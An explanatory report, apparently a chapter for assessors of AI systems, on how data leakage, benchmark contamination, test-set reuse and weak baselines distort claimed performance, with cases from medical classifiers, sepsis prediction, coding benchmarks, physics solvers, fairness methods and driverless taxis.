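Overall sensitivity drops from 94.0% to 91.8%, and the margin above the 90% threshold shrinks by more than half. The classifier still passes, but the evidence is weaker because it now comes from 280 melanomas instead of 400. The false-positive rate needs the same correction if the test set also includes benign lesions from the overlapping patients.

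The result for darker skin does not change, because the patients who appear in both the training and test data all happen to have lighter skin. If 15 of the 40 melanomas in darker skin had come from patients in the training data, and the classifier had found all 15, it would have found only 21 of the other 25, or 84%, and failed.

Dropping the overlapping patients gives a fair estimate only if they resemble the others. If they had large, obvious lesions and came back for several visits, the classifier might have found most of their melanomas even without training on those patients, and 91.8% would be slightly too low. The manufacturer could instead retrain the classifier without those patients and test it on all 400 melanomas, but that would test a different version of the product.

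### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a test that did not match real use involves a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose medical records software is used by more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

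In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a model on data from somewhere other than where the developer built it. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis patients, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. A buyer who required an AUC of at least 0.75 would have rejected the model based on the Michigan result, even though the figures from Epic, its developer, met that requirement.

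Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, as Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had made no arithmetical mistake, but it had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its test therefore measured how well the model anticipated what doctors were about to notice. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted.

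Illegitimate features probably contributed as well. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of this predictor among the likely reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere.

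*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and reported an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an exception. The results varied between hospitals far more than chance could explain. Research described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found worse performance where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

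Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and obtained AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's average quality how many cases it will catch with a given alert setting. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

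### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

In a 2023 paper, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that reported errors in applications of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers. By May 2024 the running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. One of the added reviews, from dermatology, reports duplicates across the training and test data.

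Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without that review the share is 48%. Neither figure estimates the error rate for machine learning as a whole, because people tend to review a field when they suspect a problem. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some errors. The share varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

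A paper affected by leakage is not necessarily wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan studied how fixing leaks changes a field's conclusions, using research on civil war prediction. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that calculates a probability from a weighted sum of factors such as poverty. A systematic search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared complete code and data.

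Four of the twelve papers had leaks, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were superior. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with filled-in values in a way that leaked, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Political scientists had built the logistic regressions to explain past wars, so nobody had tuned them for prediction.

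All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and according to Princeton University no reader could have caught the errors from the text alone. An assessor who receives only a test report has the same problem, because finding a leak usually requires the code, the data or at least a list of which patients are in which set.

Some leaks affect scores much more than others. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) reports measurements from a companion study of 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the data before splitting them into training and test sets, a standard textbook error, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Training on part of the evaluation data raised it by 0.004 to 0.024, and picking the model with the best test score raised it by about 0.04. These effects are small compared with the civil-war case, where preprocessing produced most of the apparent advantage. The two findings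 are compatible because rescaling leaks little more than averages, whereas a method that fills in missing values may use the outcome itself, so that the filled-in values contain part of the answer.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which also contains many benchmarks. This can cause contamination, a form of leakage in which benchmark items, or close copies, end up in a model's training data, even if nobody intends to cheat. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could inspect the training data and found 108 problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, in the data of a model called StarCoder-7B. The model's success rate on those problems was 4.9 times its rate on the rest. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because easy and popular problems are the most likely to be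 copied around the web.

That discovery came from an overlap search, in which investigators search the training data for long passages that also appear in benchmark items. A match is strong evidence that the model was trained on an item, but finding no match is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the item may have been translated or reworded. The main obstacle is that most developers of commercial models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders need methods that work from a model's answers.

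One such method is a fresh parallel test set, for which researchers write new items as similar as possible to the old ones. A contaminated model should do worse on the new items. But the new items may just be harder, as Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images seem to have been. Testing a comparison model that cannot have seen the benchmark, perhaps because it is older, helps to separate the two explanations. If the suspect model falls from 85% to 75% and the comparison model from 84% to 80%, greater difficulty explains roughly four of the ten points and contamination may explain the other six. The estimate is less reliable if the two models are poorly matched, and the test set stops being fresh once its items enter training data.

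Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. DetectLeak, an older detector for programming benchmarks, measures how predictable a piece of code is to the model, on the theory that memorised code is more predictable. But common code is also predictable, and according to Zhao and colleagues, DetectLeak was right only about 40 to 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

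In their own method, the researchers train a substitute model on some of the benchmark's problems and hold back the others. They record how its answers differ between the two groups, for instance in how closely they resemble the official solution and how often they pass the problem's tests. They then train a classifier to recognise the difference and apply it to the suspect model's answers. The classifier identified over 65% of the 108 problems known to have leaked into StarCoder's training data.

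That is a clear improvement, but not enough to judge reliably whether a single item has leaked. If a detector finds 65% of leaked items and also flags 20% of clean ones (an assumed figure), then on a 1,000-item benchmark with 100 leaked items, it will flag 65 leaked items and 180 clean ones, so most of the flagged items will be clean. Apart from StarCoder, the models in the main experiments had only 1.3 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

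### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent case of contamination so far involves SWE-bench Verified, an industry-standard benchmark of 500 programming tasks based on real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, and passes if its own repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the scores, and advised others to do the same.

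OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that a setting with that name might have been added in about the right version of the software.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task. GPT-5 was given the official solution and had 15 turns to get details from each model, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number.

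Such recitation is hard to explain without exposure in training, but a model that cannot recite a solution may still have learned from it. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on tasks they had seen, though it did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any score. Its other main objection to the benchmark was that many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases and no complete solutions. About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because an audit had judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results on the older benchmark, now labels that benchmark "Flawed". If a contract had required a minimum score on either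 benchmark, the requirement would have remained in force after the evidence for it no longer held.

Ganhotra (2026) concludes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include checks for leakage and a second score on a cleaner subset. The skin-cancer classifier's 91.8% is a second score of this kind.

### Why reusing a test set does less harm

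However, the evidence mentioned earlier shows that reusing the same test sets for years, on ImageNet and in Kaggle competitions, caused little overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that more overfitting was to be expected because a model designed with earlier test results in mind is no longer independent of the test data.

The Kaggle result is fairly strong evidence because, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), it is based on fresh test data from the competitions' organisers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says that results on Kaggle's public leaderboards, which entrants can see while they work, predicted the ranking on hidden data remarkably well.

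*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on using test data to choose hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training, such as how fast a model learns. The proper way to choose them is to compare results on a validation set, which is separate from both the training and the test data. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings and compared the one that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

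Selecting on the test set always raised the average score, but usually only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points. When every model had this advantage, the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of nearly equal models swapped places. But 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival when only that model had the advantage.

None of this excuses leakage in a conformity assessment. The evidence is mostly about rankings, and an inflated score can lift a system over a threshold even if the ranking stays the same. The popular benchmarks are also large, which limits the gain from luck. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 10,000 test items will typically be off by about 0.3 points through chance, and even the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about one point. The classifier's test set has only 40 melanomas in darker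 skin. If the manufacturer tried 30 versions that each find 90% in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best version would be expected to score about 98%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so they would gain less, but the risk is still much greater than on a large benchmark. Consistent with this, Fregonara and colleagues found gains of 1.3 to 2.8 points on their smallest benchmark, which had fewer than 3,000 examples to divide between training and testing.

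Reusing a test set also gives developers very little information about its contents. A developer who compares 30 test scores learns which version did best, but not the answer to any item. A model that trains on the items can learn the answers. In the same experiment, models trained on the test data scored 100% on both image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the language ones. Having the same patients in the training and test data, or coding solutions in a language model's training data, is closer to training on the test set than to reusing it.

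### Safeguards

The most effective safeguard is to divide the data by the right unit, such as by patient rather than by photograph. If each patient has four photographs and the manufacturer assigns every photograph at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, the chance that a test photograph has at least one photograph of the same patient in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Randomly assigning patients instead, with all their photographs, prevents this overlap.

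The choice of unit also determines what the manufacturer may claim. A split by patient supports a claim about new patients at the clinics that supplied the data. A claim about other clinics requires test data from clinics that contributed nothing to training, and a claim about next year's patients should be tested on data from a later period than the training data. The sepsis model shows how much these claims can differ. However, holding back whole clinics leaves fewer images for training, and a test on two clinics is weak evidence about a hundred others, however many photographs the two supply.

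Developers should use only the training patients' data for preprocessing and feature selection, which includes calculating averages, filling in missing values and choosing features. They then apply the same steps to the test patients. When data is limited, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Sasse and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation when the developer must also choose between models. The developer chooses a model by cross-validating within the four training parts, and uses the fifth part only to measure the result. Their principle is that any decision based on data must be checked on further data that played no part in the decision.

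Keeping the test set private protects against both contamination and reuse. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write in private. For material that has to be public, it recommends passwords and canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and nobody copies the questions without the string. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, advises organisers of repeated tests to prepare several test sets and to use the old one as a validation set after each round. However, outsiders cannot check a private test for wrong labels.

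Kapoor and Narayanan also propose model info sheets, in which developers argue that each type of leakage is absent. Roth doubts that documents are enough, given that the most common errors have been in the literature for more than a decade. Roth cites a program that scans code for three types of leak and recognises them with 92.9% accuracy. Such programs detect leaks only after the code has been written, whereas Roth's own software prevents the leaky step from running. It tags the data when it splits them, and its training function rejects untagged data. Developers can check a model against the validation set as often as necessary, but a second check against the test set produces an error.

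Roth describes the software's limits. A developer can alter the features before the split, or start a new session and divide the data again. The program also cannot recognise an input that contains the answer under another name, so it would not have caught the problem in the hypertension study. No one has yet tested whether people who use it make fewer mistakes. It can split data by group, which could have kept each of the classifier's patients entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. But the manufacturer would have had to specify which column holds the patient identifiers, and a patient who had visited two clinics would have needed the same identifier at both.

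## Choosing a fair comparison

Even when a test score is free of leakage, a clinic deciding whether to buy the skin-cancer classifier still needs to know how the 91.8% sensitivity compares with that of its own doctors or a rival product. Claims about AI systems are often comparisons, such as "faster than standard software", "more accurate than a dermatologist" or "as safe as a human driver". Each comparison rests on two measurements, and the developer usually has a reason to want a good result only for its own system.

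A weak baseline is a competing method that performs worse in the comparison than it could. It may be outdated or inefficient, or it may be a good method that the researchers barely tuned. It may also have had less computing power, or have been slower only because it was run to a higher standard of accuracy. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, distinguish "baseline hacking", which is choosing a weak baseline, from "baseline nerfing", which is choosing a strong one and tuning it less. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 3, it compared the model with GPT-4, although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. Google compared a Gemini score on a maths benchmark, based on a majority vote among 32 answers, with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting. Leech and colleagues offer such cases as proof that the practices exist, not as an estimate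 of how common they are, and they accept that nerfing can happen by accident.

The classifier's manufacturer could mislead buyers with accurate figures. Suppose the classifier finds 91.8% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of benign lesions, while a rival product finds 88% and wrongly flags 4%. The manufacturer could advertise its higher sensitivity. But lowering the rival's decision cutoff until it also flags 10% of benign lesions might raise its sensitivity to 93%. Comparing the products' sensitivity at the same false-positive rate is necessary to show which one better distinguishes melanomas from benign lesions.

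### Faster than standard solvers

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from computational physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid vary over space and time. Engineers solve them approximately by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. Researchers have trained neural networks on these solutions, hoping to produce new ones faster.

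McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. They found 82. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver, in four that it did worse, and in two that the results were similar or mixed. McGreivy and Hakim then checked the 76 claims that machine learning did better against two rules.

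McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A network is usually trained on solutions from a very accurate solver and ends up less accurate than that solver. Comparing their running times is unfair, because the solver could also run faster on a coarser grid. One well-known network is the Fourier neural operator. Its developers reported that it took 0.005 seconds per solution while a standard solver took 2.2 seconds, a factor of 440, and they advertised speedups of up to a thousand times. When McGreivy and Hakim compared it with a coarser solver of similar accuracy, the network was only seven times faster.

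The second rule is to compare with an efficient method. Standard methods for the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest. One paper's baseline for a one-dimensional problem was a program written for two dimensions. In three papers, the researchers included a stronger baseline in the results or appendix but used a weaker one for the comparison in the abstract.

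Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. About 40 broke the rule on equal accuracy and 25 broke the rule on efficient methods; some broke both. Fourteen papers made a fair comparison, and two were unclear. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains, so a very large advantage is a reason to check the baseline more closely.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed machine learning in seven. One network, reported to be 12 times faster than standard methods, was 35 to 500 times slower than a better standard method. In the other three cases, machine learning still did better, but by a smaller margin. Two reported thousandfold speedups, including the one for the Fourier neural operator, fell to sevenfold.

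The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The figure of 79% has a broader basis, but it depends on the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and wrote to each paper's authors. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed, six disagreed and two added information. The replies led them to change six of their 76 entries. Their count covers only fluid equations, so it doesn't show how often other fields use weak baselines.

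### What researchers leave out

Weak baselines inflate published results, and reporting bias keeps other results from being published. McGreivy and Hakim examined 232 abstracts that included experimental results from machine learning on such equations. Of these, 220 included only positive results, 12 included both positive and negative ones, and none included only negative ones.

They also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know to be much slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. All 60 papers used a standard solver to check the network's accuracy, so the researchers must have known how long it took. Only seven gave the relative speed, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 (80%) gave it in the abstract.

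The contrast between 80% and 8% is somewhat unfair, because the group of 76 included only papers that compared speeds somewhere, while the other group had no such condition. But even without a comparison, it is striking that 53 of 60 papers were silent. An assessor who reads only the published literature on a method will see a better record than the method actually has.

### Counting the cost of training

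Even a fair race between a network and a solver leaves out the time spent on preparing the network. Someone has to run the standard solver many times to produce training data, and then train on the results. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many solutions a user needs before this investment pays off. If *C* is the cost of data and training, *t*ₛ the solver's time per solution at equal accuracy and *t*ₙ the network's, the break-even number is

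*N* = *C* / (*t*ₛ − *t*ₙ).

Suppose preparing the network takes 100,000 seconds and the network then takes 0.01 seconds per solution. Compared with a solver that takes one second per solution, the network saves time overall after about 101,000 solutions. If the solver can reach the same accuracy in 0.02 seconds by using a coarser grid, the network saves time only after ten million solutions.

Two studies from 2026 measured this number. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that on simple textbook problems, a network could need hundreds of thousands of uses before it saved computation overall. On flows around several obstacles, which take much more computation to simulate, a few thousand uses were usually enough. They are more optimistic than McGreivy and Hakim, but their count leaves out the computation other groups used to pretrain some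 of the models on general physics data. The networks' errors also grew as the problems became harder.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, seem to find the opposite. In their tests of a Fourier neural operator on flow through porous material, refining the grid from 64 to 512 cells per side raised the break-even number from about 30,000 to 900,000. The two results are consistent when the network and the solver are compared at equal accuracy. A finer grid made the network slower but hardly more accurate, so a coarse, fast solver could still match it. With complicated flows, coarse solvers fail, and only a slow solver matches the network. Huang and colleagues also calculate that, in one application from the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, the 440-fold speedup per solution falls to about 1.5-fold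 when preparation is included.

### Baselines in language-model research

Papers on language-model reasoning often compare a model against a baseline of the same model before extra training. This training is often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards answers that meet some criterion, usually correctness.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested many small reasoning models under the same conditions, with suitable settings for each. The makers of one family, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several maths tests over the DeepSeek model they started from, but the re-test found no statistically significant gain. Most other models built on that DeepSeek model did no better, but one, DeepScaleR, rose from 28.7% to 37.0% on a 2024 maths competition and from 22.3% to 30.3%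 on the 2025 edition. Training on worked solutions from larger models, a different technique, also gave gains that held up.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had under-reported the model's score before training. One paper reported that training with even random rewards improved a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a set of 500 maths problems. It gave the model's score before training as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. With that higher starting score, the gain would be about six points.

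Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without running the models. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a reader made the good point that a more forgiving test program might add 15 points both before and after training, which would leave the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not repeat the tests because, as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models. The reader then suggested that the seven papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions. This criticism is weaker than saying the papers were wrong, and it fits the evidence better.

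A software bug can unintentionally weaken a baseline. The standard way to train reasoning models is to use worked solutions first and reinforcement learning afterwards, but several groups had reported that mixing the two stages worked better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the apparent advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, DeepSpeed processes each batch of examples in portions and should add up the corrections from all of them, but in one configuration it used only those from the first portion. The new methods ran on other software, so the bug weakened only the baseline.

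Fixing this bug and a smaller one raised the average score of a model trained on worked solutions from 48.3 to 54.0. The standard recipe, which adds reinforcement learning, averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best of five rivals. On a second model the gap was larger, 43.7 to 21.5. One of the rivals, SRFT, had appeared to lead because of unequal tuning. Its developers trained their baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used, and better settings raised the baseline by 5.5 points. SRFT still led by 62.5 to 59.9 on tests outside mathematics. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five rivals, once each, and used published scores for the others. However, their corrected baseline also beat the published maths averages of the two they re-ran.

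Developers seldom look for bugs when a baseline scores poorly, because a low score makes their new method look good. Limozin and colleagues recommend training the baseline in a second, independent program and checking that the scores agree, as theirs did (54.0 and 53.8). An assessor can make a simpler request and ask for evidence that the developer's version of the baseline reaches its best published score.

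### Seven years of fairness methods

Methods are harder to compare when they trade one quality for another. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed postprocessing, a simple way to equalise error rates between groups. The developer trains an ordinary model that gives each person a risk score, then sets a different cutoff for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this with more elaborate methods that alter the training data or the training process. Cruz and Hardt tested such claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) by training 11,000 models.

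"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required postprocessing to equalise error rates exactly but allowed their own methods to leave a small gap, which makes higher accuracy possible. They had also built the rival methods on different underlying models, so a better result might have come from a better model rather than the fairness method.

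The following invented figures show both errors. Model A is an ordinary model, and model B comes from a new fairness method.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in error rates between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cutoff | 82% | 20 points |
| A, cutoffs set for no gap | 79% | 0 points |
| B, as its developers built it | 80% | 5 points |
| B, cutoffs set for accuracy only | 81% | 18 points |
| A, cutoffs set for a 5-point gap | 80.5% | 5 points |

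Model A scores 79% when it has to close the gap completely, and model B scores 80% when it is allowed a gap of five points. The developers of B might compare these two scores and announce an improvement, but A reaches 80.5% when it is also allowed a five-point gap.

The fourth row is what Cruz and Hardt call unprocessing. They take a model produced by a fairness method, ignore the fairness requirement, and choose the group cutoffs that give the highest accuracy. This shows how good the model's risk scores are in themselves, so a researcher can compare them with an ordinary model's. The researcher then sets new cutoffs on the better model for each size of gap that a user might accept.

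Cruz and Hardt applied this procedure to 20 combinations of models and fairness methods, each with 50 different settings, using American survey data about income, employment, health insurance and similar matters. In every case, they took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and gave it group-specific cutoffs. At every level of inequality, it matched or beat all the other models, within statistical error.

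The elaborate methods had some use, since a fairness method had produced the most accurate underlying model on three of the five main datasets. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, because one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. If so, part of the apparent benefit of fairness training came from using more compute.

Hardt helped to invent the winning method, which is a reason for caution, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results. Their result also agrees with a 2016 theorem that if a model's risk scores are close to the best possible, postprocessing them is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Models for tables of survey answers may well produce scores that good. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, so their result may not apply to the skin-cancer classifier. They tested only methods with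 usable public software, and equality of error rates was the only definition of fairness they examined. Separate cutoffs for each group also require knowing each person's group, so a clinic would have to record skin tone before using the classifier. Still, a manufacturer who sells a specially trained "fair" version should show that it beats the ordinary version with separate cutoffs.

### Better than a human

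Whether a program has reached "human level" depends on which people the researchers recruit for the comparison. Liao and colleagues, in their review of evaluation failures, cite a study in which five people labelled ImageNet pictures, with error rates from 2.7% to 8.1%. A program with a 5% error rate would be better than the worst of these labellers and worse than the best.

Leech and colleagues point out that researchers can weaken human baselines too. In a medical comparison, this can happen when the study limits what the doctors see. A dermatologist in a clinic can look at the rest of the patient's skin and ask whether a mole has changed. If the study shows the dermatologist only a photograph, because that is all the classifier can use, it measures how well doctors do without much of their usual information. The result may be relevant to a service that works from photographs alone, but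 not to a decision about replacing clinic visits.

Error trade-offs matter as much when comparing a classifier with doctors as when comparing two programs. Suppose dermatologists who view the test photographs find 88% of the melanomas and wrongly flag 5% of benign lesions. The classifier finds 91.8% of the melanomas but wrongly flags twice as many benign lesions. Doctors have no cutoff that an evaluator can adjust, so the evaluator should use validation data to adjust the classifier's cutoff until it also flags 5%. If it then finds only 85% of the melanomas, the dermatologists are better. At the original cutoff, the manufacturer can claim that the classifier catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary examinations, not that it is more accurate than a dermatologist.

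### Automated and human driving

Driverless taxis have produced the largest comparison between an AI system and people doing the same job. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published results for Waymo, the leading American operator. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

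Waymo's advantage depends on which human crash rate it is compared with. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Against that baseline, Waymo's rate would be only 39% lower. But the national rate is a poor match for city taxis, partly because it includes long motorway journeys, which have fewer crashes per mile. For example, if people had one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities, and drove equally far on each, their average would be 2.5. A taxi that worked only in cities and had three crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 20% higher than that average, but 25% lower than that of people driving on the same streets.

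The national rate also counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved, whereas an operator counts every crash that one of its own cars is in. If every crash involved two vehicles, a national rate of 2.1 crashes per million miles would mean that the average driver was in 4.2 crashes per million miles driven.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report even minor contacts, while people often settle a small bump without calling the police. Comparing all reported driverless taxi crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers therefore makes the taxis look worse than they are. Researchers can limit both counts to crashes that the police would record, or raise the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, but the second method requires estimating how many go unreported.

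The same cars and miles can give different results depending on how crashes are defined. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of 7.1 million Waymo miles by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. The cars' rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower. The study corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

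Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The same paper on pricing describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. Claims for property damage were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and claims for injuries were 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent models with modern driver assistance, which could be a stronger baseline because many human drivers have old cars. Liability claims largely reflect who was at fault, which may be why these reductions are larger than those in crash counts.

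A later study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, without using mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than other crashes, they make up a smaller share of the total, and the paper's results agree with the earlier finding. However, a smaller share does not show that the total number of crashes has fallen, since the other types might have increased.

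Averages over several cities hide large differences between them. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that, in the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. An operator's overall figure therefore depends on where it drives. If human drivers on a fleet's routes would have 90% of their crashes in Phoenix and 10% in San Francisco, the fleet's overall reduction would be 72%. If those crashes were split evenly between the two cities, the overall reduction for the same cars would be 55.5%.

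In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 actual crashes and about 1,026 expected ones. The expected number is an estimate of how many crashes people would have had on the same roads, so the claim is only as reliable as that estimate. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on automated driving is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

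Police records, insurance claims and a study from outside the company together provide good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in most of the cities where they operate. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and the evidence does not apply to other operators or to cities with different roads and weather. It is also weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers have roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles nationally, so they would be expected to have fewer than one in 50 million miles.

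### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who meets a claim of "better than" or "as safe as" can put these questions to the developer:

- What would the user do without the system? The baseline should be the best realistic alternative, such as a current rival product or the doctors who now do the work.
- Who ran the baseline, and does it reach its best published score? If it falls short, the developer should look for a bug or poor settings before claiming a win.
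- Did both sides have the same tuning effort, computing power, time and information? If not, does the difference also exist in real use?
- Were they compared at the same level of accuracy or the same rate of false alarms?
- Do both figures count the same events in the same units, on the same kinds of roads or patients?
- Does the advantage hold in each city, clinic or group, or only on average?
- Which other comparisons did the developer make, and what did they show?
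- Does the cost include collecting data and training, and how much use would it take to recover it?
- If the claim is "as safe as", how much worse could the system be and still qualify? Suppose dermatologists find 90% of melanomas and the assessor accepts a shortfall of two points. The manufacturer then has to show that the classifier finds at least 88%. A test that merely fails to detect a difference is not enough, because a very small test would fail to detect almost any difference.

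## Checking the test items, the labels and the scoring

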